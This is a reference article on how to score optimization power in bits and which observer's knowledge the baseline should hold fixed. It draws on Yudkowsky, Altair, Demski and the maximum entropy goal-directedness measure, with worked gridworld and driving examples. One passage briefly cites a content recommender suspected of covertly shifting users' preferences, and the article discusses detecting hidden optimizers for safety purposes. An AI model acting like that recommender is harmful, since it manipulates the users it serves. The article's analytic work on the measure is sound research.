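# Which observer's knowledge to hold fixed when measuring optimization power

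## How optimization power is scored, and where the observer enters

Optimization power measures, in bits, how strongly a process pushes the world toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. To compute it, one takes the process's result and works out how probable a result at least that good would have been on some baseline expectation. The less probable it was, the higher the score. A person who fixes a tractor, a rocket that carries a sample home and a species that adapts to a new climate all end up in states that chance alone would hardly ever produce, and the measure is meant to quantify how unlikely those states are. The subject belongs to the theory of agency, which studies what it is for something to pursue a goal. Much of the discussion has taken place on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum.

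The baseline is an expectation, so it depends on whose probabilities are used. The observer is the person or idealised reasoner who assigns those probabilities, and the information set is what the observer is allowed to know when assigning them. Changing the information set can change the score a great deal, even when the process and its result stay the same. Writers have proposed or assumed different observers: someone who does not know how the optimizer works, someone who does not know its goal, the optimizer itself before it deliberates, a human analyst, and an observer with limited computation. Others would take the baseline from an experiment or from physics.

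### The formula

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gave the measure its usual form. Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory, starts from two inputs. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a measure over the space of outcomes, which for a finite space can be a plain count. Take the outcome that occurred, add up the measure of every outcome that ranks as high or higher, and divide by the total. That gives the size of the target relative to the space around it. Real optimizers hit targets so small that the fraction is awkward to write down (Yudkowsky's illustration is the number of times one would have to shuffle the letters of a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's), so he takes the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal:

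OP(x) = log₂ (1 / T(x)) = −log₂ T(x)

Here x is the outcome achieved, and the tail probability T(x) is the total probability, under the baseline distribution, of all outcomes at least as good as x.

For example, if a process reaches the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, two of the eight are at least that good, so T is 2/8, or 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) also uses this example. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each additional bit halves the share of the baseline that is at least as good as the outcome reached.

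Ties between outcomes lower the score. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair (2023) ranks the results of three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, because only one of the eight possible sequences has three heads. Two heads score 1 bit, because four of the eight have two or more.

The formula uses only the ordering of outcomes, not how much better one is than another, so the second best of three outcomes earns the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. mattmacdermott tried to fix this with utility functions, which assign a number to how good each outcome is, but both versions had problems. One measures every utility from the worst outcome, so adding an imaginary outcome with zero probability and a huge negative utility pushes every other outcome's score toward zero. In the other, based on work by the alignment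 researcher John Wentworth, multiplying all the utilities by a constant increases the number of bits, although it doesn't change what an agent would choose. The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), formally states a set of desired properties for a measure and shows that no measure can have all of them. The ordinal formula at least requires only two choices, the ordering and the baseline.

Dovetail, a research group that works on the foundations of agency, reserves "optimization power" for a rate, the amount of optimization per unit of time. Yudkowsky earlier used the term for the total number of bits, however long the process took.

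A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimizer than it looks. Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence for the processes that produce them, and a commenter replied that tail probabilities alone are not enough to support that conclusion. If we know in advance that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome counts against the presence of an optimizer, even though the chance of doing so well without one is only 1 in 1,024. The commenter is right about the inference. Judging whether an optimizer exists also requires the probability of the outcome given that it does, and the formula never uses that number. It measures only distance from a baseline, so the score depends heavily on which baseline is chosen.

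### What changes when the observer changes

Counting outcomes still depends on an observer's view of the world, because it treats all outcomes as equally likely. One commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrated this with a mock list in which the first outcome is that the laws of physics continue to hold and the rest are "a zillion" ways for them to break. Anything that prefers the first outcome then counts as a superb optimizer. If the list had 1,023 ways for physics to break, a stone lying in a field would score 10 bits, because the first outcome is one of 1,024.

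mattmacdermott replaces the count with a default distribution, which is someone's beliefs about the outcome if nobody acts or if the agent takes some default action. Two bits then means that the default probability of doing this well was one quarter. Altair is more explicit that the choice is open, and in a draft gives the question to settle as "the optimization is surprising, with respect to what expectation?"

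Altair works through two invented cases. In the first, space probes land on a planet hidden by fog, and they keep rolling long distances and gathering in clusters. Someone who knows only that the planet is roughly round expects a probe to stay near where it landed and is surprised by the clusters, while someone who knows that large craters cover the surface expects the probes to roll to the bottom and isn't surprised. In the second case, a rocket takes samples from the planet back to Earth. One baseline spreads probability evenly over the whole volume of space that contains both planets. Another takes the energy in the fuel as known and gives equal weight to every outcome that releases it. A third admits only orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. Altair concludes that the more one assumes about the system, the less surprising the rocket's arrival becomes.

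How much the choice matters follows from the formula. Let observers A and B look at the same outcome x and agree on the ordering. Subtract one score from the other:

OP_A(x) − OP_B(x) = log₂ ( T_B(x) / T_A(x) )

The scores differ by the logarithm of the ratio of the two tail probabilities. Altair uses a formula of the same form to measure the distance a system travels from one state to a better one under a single distribution. In the rule above, the state stays fixed and the distribution changes.

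The gap can be very large. A commenter in the same thread imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. If observer A spreads probability evenly over 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds, pressing the first button earns 100 bits. Observer B knows about the buttons and expects somebody to press one at random, so the best world has a baseline probability of one half and earns 1 bit. The commenter objected that the two presses are equally easy but get very different scores. B's baseline removes nearly all of that difference, and the only reason is that it includes a fact that A's lacks.

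A change of observer can move different systems' scores by different amounts, so it can affect how the systems compare. The same commenter notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. In a made-up example, one person gets a plain taco in the desert, another gets a very good dinner in Berkeley, and everyone agrees that the dinner is the better meal. The first observer does not know where either person is, but the second does.

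| Outcome | Tail probability, place unknown | Score | Tail probability, place known | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain taco in the desert | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| Very good dinner in Berkeley | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The first observer ranks the Berkeley diner as the stronger optimizer, while the second ranks the desert traveller higher. Altair's remark that knowledge makes outcomes less surprising does not always hold, because in this example learning the traveller's location raised the traveller's score by 8 bits. Knowledge of how an optimizer works tends to lower its score, while knowledge of its surroundings can raise or lower it.

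If two systems face the same task under the same ordering, and each observer applies one baseline to both, the system with the better outcome never scores lower, because its tail is part of the other's tail. Average scores, which are needed for systems that behave differently from run to run, can still change places between observers. In the earlier example with eight outcomes, system P always reaches the second best, while system Q reaches the best half of the time and the worst half of the time. If the eight outcomes are equally likely, P averages 2 bits and Q averages 1.5. For an observer who gives the best outcome a probability of 1/64 and the best two together a probability of 1/4, P still averages 2 bits, but Q's successes are worth 6 bits each and its average is 3.

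### The objection from knowing how the system works

Garrett Baker raised the most general complaint in the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Baker argued that if the score depends on a prior, learning about the inner workings of an agent would make its outputs objectively less optimized. An optimization algorithm would even stop being one once someone wrote it, because the programmer would know what outcome it will reach. Baker knew of various fixes but found them ad hoc.

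Altair answered that this misreads the measure, which is the surprise one would feel if one believed that no optimization process was present. Someone who knows that an optimizer is present will not be surprised that it optimizes, but that is not the surprise being measured. On this reading, knowing the mechanism makes the result less surprising to the observer without changing the score. The 2008 text supports Altair, since Yudkowsky describes the quantity there as the surprise "conditional on the hypothesis that there were no optimization processes around".

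Baker still objected that nothing would ever be an optimizer to an observer who knows everything. Baker thought a definition that depends on somebody's prior was as far from fundamental as defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair then separated the measure from the definition. In Altair's account, optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and the bits only measure how much of it there was, much as length measures how much of an object there is. Another commenter disputed the comparison because length belongs to the object, while the bits depend on somebody's picture of the world. The commenter called finding the right default distribution "the entire problem, basically".

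The same worry had surfaced a year earlier in *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), a post by four researchers including Abram Demski. It tried to connect the standard theory of rational choice with the idea of a system that steers itself into a small target region. "Small" most naturally means improbable, but the region is no longer improbable to an observer who believes that an optimizer is at work. A reader proposed using the probability of the target in the absence of any agent. One of the post's writers replied that this is easy if the observer is unsure whether the agent is present, because the observer's beliefs then already contain a distribution for the case without it. If the agent is certainly there, someone has to construct that distribution, and the writers knew of no principled way to do it. They pointed to Demski's idea of Vingean agency, the kind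 seen by an observer who cannot predict an agent's actions but can predict that they will serve its goal.

Altair's reply answers Baker's objection as Baker first put it. The programmer who knows where the algorithm will land can still ask how likely that outcome was without the algorithm. But the reply doesn't give a unique answer to that question, because "conditional on no optimizer" fits both of the baselines mentioned by the reader of the 2022 post, which were to remove the agent altogether or to leave it in place and let it act at random. These baselines give very different scores for a person who opens a lock with a four-digit combination. If the person is removed, the lock stays shut, so the tail probability is close to zero and the score has no useful upper limit. If the person stays and enters one combination at random, the tail probability is 1 in 10,000, which gives a score of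 13.3 bits.

Full knowledge still causes a problem, in a different form. An observer who could predict exactly what would happen without the optimizer puts all of the baseline's probability on one outcome. The score is 0 if the optimizer did no better than that outcome. If it did better, the tail probability is zero and the score is infinite, however small the improvement. Another participant in the thread, who defended the measure with the example of a room-tidying robot, noted that the baseline must not contain probabilities of zero. That rule is sensible, but it requires the observer to stay a little uncertain about the world without the optimizer too.

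### What a calibrated observer scores

Baker's remark about an observer who knows everything is a special case of a more general result. The result holds for any observer, even one who knows little, whose beliefs are accurate and all go into the baseline. The derivation and the numbers that illustrate it are this reference's own.

An observer is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies with which the system's outcomes occur, including the optimizer's effect. If the outcomes are continuous, so that exact ties have probability zero, then the tail probability T of the outcome that occurs is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, for any system and any preference ordering. This is because the baseline matches the real frequencies, so an outcome lands in the baseline's best 10 percent 10 percent of the time, and in its best 1 percent 1 percent of the time. In general, the probability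 that T is at most t equals t, for every t between 0 and 1.

The score is −log₂ T. It exceeds s bits exactly when T is below 2⁻ˢ, which happens with probability 2⁻ˢ. A quantity with that property has an exponential distribution with rate ln 2, and its mean is

E[OP] = ∫₀¹ −log₂ t dt = 1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

When the observer's full and accurate beliefs are the baseline, the average score does not depend on the system. A superhuman planner and a roulette wheel both average 1.44 bits. The median score is 1 bit, which Altair notes in a footnote is in some sense the default amount, since a randomly chosen state has an even chance of beating the median. Altair was uneasy about this because an average state felt like it should score zero, and preferred to work with differences between states.

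For discrete outcomes the average is at most 1.44 bits. If a random draw breaks every tie, so that outcomes of equal rank fall into a strict order, the new tail probability is again uniform, with a mean score of 1.44 bits. The original tail probability counted all the tied outcomes, so it is at least as large as the new one, and the original score is therefore no higher. Eight equally likely outcomes without ties in preference average 1.09 bits, and a fair coin on which one prefers heads averages half a bit.

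The fully informed observer at the end of this scale is the predictor Laplace imagined, who could compute the whole future from a complete description of the present. That observer gives the actual outcome a probability of 1, so the tail probability is also 1 and every system always scores 0 bits.

A simple program that draws N candidates at random from a continuous range and keeps the best one shows the loss. A larger N means more optimization. The first observer doesn't know about the selection and uses a single random draw as the baseline, so the average score is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) / ln 2. This gives 1.44 bits for N = 1, 3.92 bits for N = 8 and about 10.8 bits for N = 1,000, which is a reasonable scale of strength. The second observer knows N and includes the selection in the baseline, so the average is 1.44 bits for all three values of N.

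When the observer is partly ignorant, the score again partly separates strong programs from weak ones. Suppose that half of the programs in a collection use N = 1 and half use N = 1,000, and that an observer knows this but cannot tell which kind is running. The average score over the whole collection is still 1.44 bits, because the observer is calibrated about the collection. But the strong programs average about 2.44 bits and the weak ones about 0.44, a difference that exists only because the observer doesn't know which kind is running.

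Other ways of measuring concentration also require a choice of baseline. A reader of the 2022 post suggested replacing the small target with the entropy of the observer's probability distribution, reasoning that a powerful optimizer narrows down what will happen. One of the writers answered that in continuous spaces the usual generalisations of entropy also depend on a choice, either of coordinates for the space or of a reference measure on it.

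So Baker's objection holds against one baseline, the observer's complete and accurate beliefs, and is stronger there than Baker made it. Any useful baseline must leave out something an accurate observer would know, and someone has to choose what. Altair and Yudkowsky leave out the optimizer's presence. One could instead leave out the mechanism and keep the goal, or leave out the goal, or keep every fact and leave out the computation that would connect them. Ignorance alone doesn't make a baseline useful, as shown by the stone that scores 10 bits for obeying physics.

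### Three tests for an observer

A choice of observer is **stable** if the score stays the same when only the observer's knowledge changes. For example, reading the system's manual should not change the score if the system, its goal and the outcome are the same. Yudkowsky's condition is meant to ensure this, and it succeeds to the extent that people agree on what the world would look like without the optimizer. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a fully informed observer's score never changes.

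The second requirement is that the score be **non-trivial**, meaning it separates strong optimizers from weak ones. For the program that keeps the best of N draws, the score should rise with N. The arithmetic above shows that a calibrated observer's full beliefs fail this requirement when used as the baseline. A baseline that gives every improvement an infinite score also fails, because it gives the smallest success the same score as the largest.

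Finally, the score should be **safety-relevant**, meaning that it should track something that bears on harm. Altair's stated reason for studying optimization is that artificial general intelligence, which people are now building, may become the most powerful optimization process there has been. But a system can score highly without being dangerous. Dovetail gives the example of a ball rolling into a valley, which is an optimizing system in the broad sense but isn't trying to bring about the change, as an agent would be. Similarly, a probe in one of Altair's craters can score a good number of bits and be harmless. Giving a dangerous program a low score would be a more serious error. If an engineer studies such a program until its behaviour is fully predictable and includes that knowledge in the baseline, the program's score falls to zero, but it can still do the same damage.

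## The drive to the airport: an observer who does not know how the optimizer works

One way to keep a program's score from disappearing once an engineer has studied it is to leave knowledge of how the program works out of the baseline. The observer would then know the optimizer's goal and environment, but not how it chooses its actions. Yudkowsky described an observer close to this in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), shortly before his post on the measure itself. A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. At each intersection, the visitor can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or drive straight on. The visitor is still confident that the car will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took different turns.

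That confidence rests on the visitor's beliefs that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. The visitor can hold these beliefs without knowing the streets. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about chess. A weak player who tries to guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, will guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. Believing that Kasparov is the better player changes only the weak player's prediction of who will win.

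Yudkowsky does not score the drive in that post. To score it, we have to decide how the passenger's ignorance of the friend's mind affects the baseline, and there are two ways to interpret that ignorance.

### Two baselines for the same passenger

The baseline could be the passenger's actual beliefs, in which the turns are uncertain but arrival is nearly certain. Or it could replace the friend's choices with a random turn at every intersection and keep the passenger's other beliefs, including those about the streets, the airport's location and the flight time. Abram Demski, who reconstructed the example this way in 2023, pointed out that these two baselines differ. The passenger also sees the turns as random, but expects the car to arrive on time whichever turns it takes.

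A small invented street grid shows how far apart the two scores are. The car stands at an intersection, facing east, and the airport is three blocks east and three blocks north. At every intersection the driver can turn left, turn right or go straight, but can't turn back. The shortest drive is six blocks, and 20 routes have that length. Eight blocks is also short enough to catch the flight, but any longer drive is too late, and all missed flights are equally bad. Suppose the passenger also has a map, so we can work out every probability.

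The passenger gives the friend a 97 percent chance of taking a shortest route, a 2 percent chance of a two-block detour and a 1 percent chance of missing the flight. For the random-turns baseline, six intersections with three options each allow 729 sequences of turns, and 20 of those are shortest routes. Eight intersections allow 6,561 sequences, of which 285 reach the airport within eight blocks.

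| Result of the drive | Tail probability, passenger's beliefs | Score | Tail probability, random turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 97/100 | 0.04 bits | 20/729 | 5.2 bits |
| Two-block detour | 99/100 | 0.01 bits | 285/6,561 | 4.5 bits |
| Missed flight | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

A perfect drive scores almost nothing when the passenger's own beliefs are the baseline, even though the choice of route surprises the passenger. If the 20 shortest routes seem equally likely to the passenger, the one the friend takes had a probability of just under 5 percent, or 4.4 bits of surprise. But the passenger doesn't care which of the 20 the friend takes, so they all count as equally good outcomes and the surprise adds nothing to the score.

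Under this baseline, the passenger also measures less optimization the more competent they believe the driver to be. A passenger who gave the friend only a 5 percent chance of finding a shortest route would score the same drive at 4.3 bits. We would expect this pattern from the earlier result that calibrated observers' average score cannot exceed 1.44 bits, whoever is driving.

Random turns make a much better baseline. A friend who always takes a shortest route scores 5.2 bits every time, while a driver who turns at random averages 0.2 bits, because that driver misses the flight about 96 percent of the time. A shortest route scores higher on a harder drive, reaching 9.2 bits if the airport is six blocks east and six north.

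The random-turns baseline also answers an objection to Yudkowsky's example. A commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* remarked that a pinball's path is very hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole, and asked whether gravity is therefore a genius. In *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* (2012), a later discussion of the same post, a reader made the same complaint using coins, since no single toss is predictable but a long run will come out close to half heads. Both readers are right that unpredictable steps with a predictable result do not identify an optimizer. But the pinball would still fall into the hole if every bounce were random, so the machine scores about 0 bits, whereas playing random legal moves would lose Kasparov the game. Another commenter drew nearly this distinction, observing that probabilities for each bounce are enough to predict where the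 ball ends up, but predicting Kasparov's result requires knowing that he is trying to win.

### Forgetting the driver

Nobody actually holds the beliefs that the random-turns baseline assumes. The passenger has to forget that the friend is a capable agent while keeping every other belief, and Demski objected to this. It's easy enough in the car, where everyone can see who is driving, but Demski doubted that there is a general procedure. To forget an agent selectively, one must first identify which part of the world it is, so an algorithm for building the baseline would probably contain an agency detector. In Demski's view, the measure can therefore be used to check an agent one has already found, but not to find one.

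Even in the car example, it isn't obvious how much of the passenger's knowledge to set aside. The passenger believes that they left early enough, partly because the friend plans well. If the friend chose the departure time, then it should be treated as random too. Suppose a random departure would have been early enough half the time. The tail probability then halves, and the score for a shortest route rises from 5.2 to 6.2 bits. *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) quotes a summary of the measure that goes further, defining it by how improbable success would be if the process "were not present". Without a driver, the car would never leave the kerb, so the score would have no useful upper limit, as with the lock that nobody tried to open.

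The score also depends on how finely the drive is divided into choices. One participant in the discussion of Demski's essay asked what would happen if the observer had to choose joint angles or muscle forces rather than whole actions. The friend, too, makes steering corrections as well as turns. If each block takes ten corrections, and a random correction keeps the car on the road half the time, then the six blocks add 60 bits and the same drive scores about 65. The extra bits measure the difficulty of keeping the car on the road, which the passenger took for granted when the random choices were left, right and straight on.

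Altair defended the practice of leaving a known optimizer out of the baseline in a comment that appears in *All of Alex_Altair's Comments + Replies*. Sometimes the observer has no knowledge of the optimizer to set aside. A walker who climbs a hill expecting natural forest and finds a grid of suburban houses held the baseline beliefs a moment earlier, and at once infers that some optimization process was at work. At other times the observer knows the optimizer. When Altair admires a friend's competence, the natural comparison is with what a typical person would have done in the friend's place. Altair thought that people's models of the world let them make this kind of substitution with meaningful results, and did not find it strange to single out a known optimizer and imagine it removed.

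Demski agreed that people can do this but doubted that a satisfying mathematical notion lies behind it, especially one that doesn't already rely on something to detect the agent. Demski's alternative, endorsement, lets the observer's honest beliefs be the baseline. Altair instead proposed comparing the path a system takes with all the paths it could have taken, an idea that draws on accounts of optimization as movement toward an attractor.

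Using Altair's typical person as the baseline instead of random turns changes the score. If a typical local driver finds a shortest route half the time, the friend's drive scores 1 bit instead of 5.2. This is a sensible measure of how much better the friend is than other drivers, but a poor measure of how strongly the friend steers the car, because every driver would score 0 in a city where everybody drives perfectly.

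Randomizing each part of the scene in turn and measuring how many bits it scores can't replace a detector, because too many parts would score bits. If random ignition timing would get the car to the airport one time in a million, the engine scores about 20 bits for the drive, nearly four times as much as the driver. A bridge on the route would also score highly if a random arrangement of its steel would almost never carry traffic. Demski is right that we need something other than the score to identify the driver, and not the engine, as the optimizer. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to discover agents by measuring optimization power. It matters less to someone who only wants to compare two drivers, since people already agree on who the drivers are.

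### Where the driver ends

People agree less readily once the driver has help. Suppose the car has satellite navigation that gives a correct instruction at every intersection, and road signs point to the airport from every intersection within three blocks of it. We can draw the optimizer's boundary around the driver alone, the driver and the navigation device, or the driver, the device and the signs. We build the baseline by forgetting everything inside the boundary that bears on the route. This leaves a driver who knows nothing about the city, follows any guidance outside the boundary, and otherwise turns at random.

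| Inside the boundary | Guidance left in the baseline | Tail probability of a shortest route | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Navigation and signs | 1 | 0 bits |
| Driver and navigation | Signs | 8/27 | 1.8 bits |
| Driver, navigation and signs | None | 20/729 | 5.2 bits |

The middle row follows from the grid. The first three turns are random, and each has a two-in-three chance of bringing the car closer to the airport. After that, the car follows the signs. The car takes the same route in every row, but the scores range from zero to the highest any driver could get on this grid.

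The parts' scores also don't add up to the score of the whole. Suppose the friend knows the city perfectly but leaves the device on. If we forget only the friend's knowledge, the device still gets the car to the airport, so the friend scores 0. If we scramble only the device, the friend ignores it and still gets there, so the device scores 0. Together they score 1.8 bits. Each scores 0 separately because the other is a complete backup.

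One could require the baseline driver to ignore all guidance and turn at random. Every boundary then gives 5.2 bits, but this credits the driver with all 5.2 bits for following a machine's directions.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this sort of dependence can't be avoided, because any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of prior commitments that includes where the system ends and its surroundings begin. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the environment, depending on the activity. In their machine learning example, a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, and its boundary can be drawn around the whole network or only the last few layers. Even a quantity as basic as the program's optimal policy,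 the best way for it to act, can differ between the two.

Their argument also bears on Demski's missing detector. Abel and colleagues discuss a causal test, developed by other researchers, for deciding which parts of a system are agents. The result depends on which variables someone puts in the causal model, so an observer could use such a detector to work out what to forget only after someone had chosen those variables. Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical and leave the formal proof to later work. They also allow that the boundary may be a special case, because moving it arguably picks out a different agent. On that view, the three rows of the table are correct scores for three different systems and don't contradict one another, but it would be a mistake to report a score without saying which system it belongs to.

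Even a carefully stated boundary leaves something unsettled in the drive example. Yudkowsky treated the friend's knowledge of the city as a relation between the friend and the city, and so as a property of both. A boundary drawn around the friend therefore leaves part of that knowledge outside. For example, the friend may remember the route only on seeing a familiar petrol station, which then works much like a road sign.

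### How the baseline does on the three tests

The passenger's own beliefs fail the test of non-triviality, so only the random-turns baseline is worth testing further.

The score doesn't change when the passenger learns about the driver. Even if the passenger read a complete account of how the friend plans a route and could predict every turn, a shortest route would still score 5.2 bits, because the baseline doesn't depend on the friend's real choices. But learning about the city can change the score. Yudkowsky's visitor has no map. Suppose the visitor thinks the airport is equally likely to be one block east and one north, or three blocks east and three north. Random turns would then produce a shortest route about one time in eight, for a score of 3.0 bits. Looking at a map changes the score to 2.2 bits in the nearer case and 5.2 in the farther one. Using the true map for everybody would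 remove the disagreement, but the score would no longer be based on what the passenger knows.

The baseline is non-trivial, since it separates a good driver from a mediocre one and a mediocre one from a random one. But the task limits what it can distinguish. No route is better than a shortest one, so an average taxi driver who finds one and a far more capable planner both score 5.2 bits on this grid. Strong optimizers score differently only on drives hard enough that some of them fail to find a shortest route.

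The result is mixed on **safety relevance**. A dangerous program's score stays the same however much an engineer learns about its reasoning, but harmless systems also score above zero. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post compared the driver to a thermostat, which keeps a room at a predictable temperature by switching the heating on and off at times that nobody can predict. Random switching would let the temperature wander, so the thermostat is credited with bits for the same reason as the driver.

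Having to know the boundary in advance is a bigger drawback, because the worrying cases include optimizers that nobody has located. Altair conceded in the exchange with Demski that theory at this level doesn't help someone look inside a neural network and tell whether it contains a powerful optimizer. The baseline also excludes only knowledge of the driver's method, and it depends on the passenger being right about the goal. If the friend secretly means to take the passenger to a warehouse across the city, and drives there by the shortest route, the passenger misses the flight and the score is 0 bits.

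## The gridworld agent: an observer who does not know the goal

The passenger scored a skilled driver at 0 bits because the passenger was wrong about where the driver was going. An observer who assumes no goal avoids that mistake but runs into a problem that Yudkowsky raised in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string of heads and tails, the observer needs some way to know that no mind wanted exactly that string.

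There are 2³⁰ possible strings, just over a billion. A preference ordering that ranks the observed string above all others gives it a score of 30 bits, but any other string would also have scored 30 bits under an ordering made to fit it. An observer who chooses the ordering before the first flip can't fit it to the result. If that observer prefers more heads, a string with 15 heads scores only 0.8 bits.

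An observer who doesn't know the goal can't choose the ordering first, and must use some of the evidence to infer what the mind wants and some to infer how powerful it is. Yudkowsky requires those conclusions to then predict events well enough to make up for the evidence used and for the added complexity of supposing that a mind exists. He compares this to sending a message, where stating a mind's goal and power should shorten the whole description of events. Giving "this exact string" as the goal doesn't shorten it, because specifying the string takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits. If the observer had listed eight strings in advance, naming one of them would take 3 bits, and if the coin then produced that string, 27 bits would be left to offset the other bits the explanation requires.

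Even a large saving doesn't justify attributing a goal to a system if a simpler explanation gives the same predictions. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to suppose that it wants to, because "the coin always comes up heads" is shorter. In Yudkowsky's account, it makes sense to talk about goals when disturbances make a system's intermediate steps hard to predict in detail, but we can still predict that it will end in a narrow range of outcomes.

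### How much a hidden goal can add to the score

The gridworld in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) is a convenient test case. A triangle moves up, down, left or right on a small map of squares and walls, with red, green, blue and magenta balloons at fixed places. Suppose the triangle is an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons and doesn't care about the others. An observer thinks the four balloons are equally likely targets and is certain the agent can reach whichever one it wants.

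With those beliefs as the baseline, an agent that wants the magenta balloon and reaches it scores 2 bits, because the tail probability is 1/4, however hard the route is. Against a baseline of random moves, the score would depend on the route. For example, if random moves reached a balloon near the start one time in ten and a balloon at the far end of a maze one time in a million, reaching them would score 3.3 and 19.9 bits.

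The same limit holds in general. Let there be n equally likely goals, let g be the agent's actual goal, and let A be the set of outcomes that g ranks at least as high as the outcome x. The observer's tail probability is the average of the probability of A over every possible goal h. That average is at least as large as the contribution from g alone:

T(x) = (1/n) Σₕ P(A | h) ≥ (1/n) P(A | g)

Taking logarithms gives

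OP(x) ≤ log₂ n + log₂ (1 / P(A | g)).

The last term is the surprise that remains after the observer learns the goal. If the observer is calibrated about what the agent does for each goal, the usual limit for calibrated observers applies, and this surprise averages at most 1.44 bits. With four balloons, the average score therefore can't exceed 3.44 bits, however capable the agent is.

Most of the score comes from the observer learning which goal the agent has. If the observer considered 1,024 possible targets instead of four, the same walk to the same balloon would score 10 bits. If the goals aren't equally likely, the first term becomes the logarithm of 1 over the probability of the actual goal, so an agent with an unlikely goal scores higher than an equally skilled agent with a common one. Competence adds to the score only if the observer doubts it, as with the passenger's own beliefs about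 the driver.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The list of possible goals is more useful as part of the hypothesis the observer tests, with random behaviour as the baseline. The observer then measures how much better they can predict the agent's moves by supposing that it has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

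In their first example, a mouse starts in the middle of a gridworld and sees cheese either to its left or to its right. It moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. To calculate its MEG:

1. Draw a causal model that links the position of the cheese, the mouse's move and whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Suppose a utility function. Here it is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
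3. For each average utility that a mouse could attain, find the policy that attains it with the most randomness, or entropy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does.
4. From this set, take the policy that best predicts the real mouse, and measure how much better its predictions are than random guesses.

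In step 3, the probability of each move is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β, the paper's "rationality parameter", sets how reliably the model mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows without limit it always makes the best move. For the real mouse, the best fit is β = ln 2. The model gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guesses, so MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit.

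For an agent that makes a series of moves, the formula is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σₜ ( log π_β(Dₜ | Sₜ) − log (1/|Dₜ|) ) ].

Here π is the agent's real policy, Dₜ is its decision at step t, Sₜ is the situation it faces and |Dₜ| is the number of options. The model policy π_β now accounts for where each move leads later, as well as the move's immediate utility.

Optimization power measured against the same random baseline gives different averages from MEG, because it scores outcomes while MEG scores the policy. Getting the cheese scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0, so the mouse that gets the cheese 80 percent of the time averages 0.8 bits and a mouse that moves at random averages 0.5. MEG gives the random mouse 0, the score Altair felt an average result should get. Multiplying every utility by a constant leaves MEG unchanged, because β adjusts to compensate. But MEG gives a mouse that avoids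 the cheese 80 percent of the time the same 0.19 as the mouse that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for an agent that does worse than random, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity.

The algorithm finds the best β by raising it while the real agent earns more utility on average than the model, and lowering it when the agent earns less. The rule uses nothing else about the agent's behaviour, so if the utility function is known, two agents with the same average utility on the same board get the same MEG, even if they take very different routes. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) discusses agents that try to explore as wide a range of paths as possible and can perform as well as agents that maximize reward, though their behaviour varies far more. If their average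 rewards match, both kinds of agent get the same MEG with respect to the reward.

For the same reason, a low MEG score can reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of purpose. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has. This method relies on someone having set the task, so it doesn't help an observer who doesn't know the goal.

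### Choosing from a class of goals

To cover that case, MacDermott and colleagues let the observer supply a class of utility functions. MEG for the class is the highest score of any member. Their example is an observer who suspects that a content recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but doesn't know in what way. For the mouse, suppose we know only that its utility depends on whether it gets the cheese. Rescaling doesn't matter, so there are three cases: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or is indifferent. The highest score is 0.19, the same as when we knew the goal.

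By Yudkowsky's accounting, the observer should have lost some bits by having to infer the goal. Suppose the observer averages the predictions of n candidates, each with its own goal and level of skill. This average gives the agent's actual sequence of moves at least 1/n of the probability that the best candidate gives it. The observer therefore loses at most log₂ n bits of the best candidate's gain over the whole run. With four balloons, the loss is at most 2 bits if the observer knows the level of skill, while the gain can grow with every step the agent takes. This limit on the loss is the same quantity that limited the score when the baseline included uncertainty about the goal.

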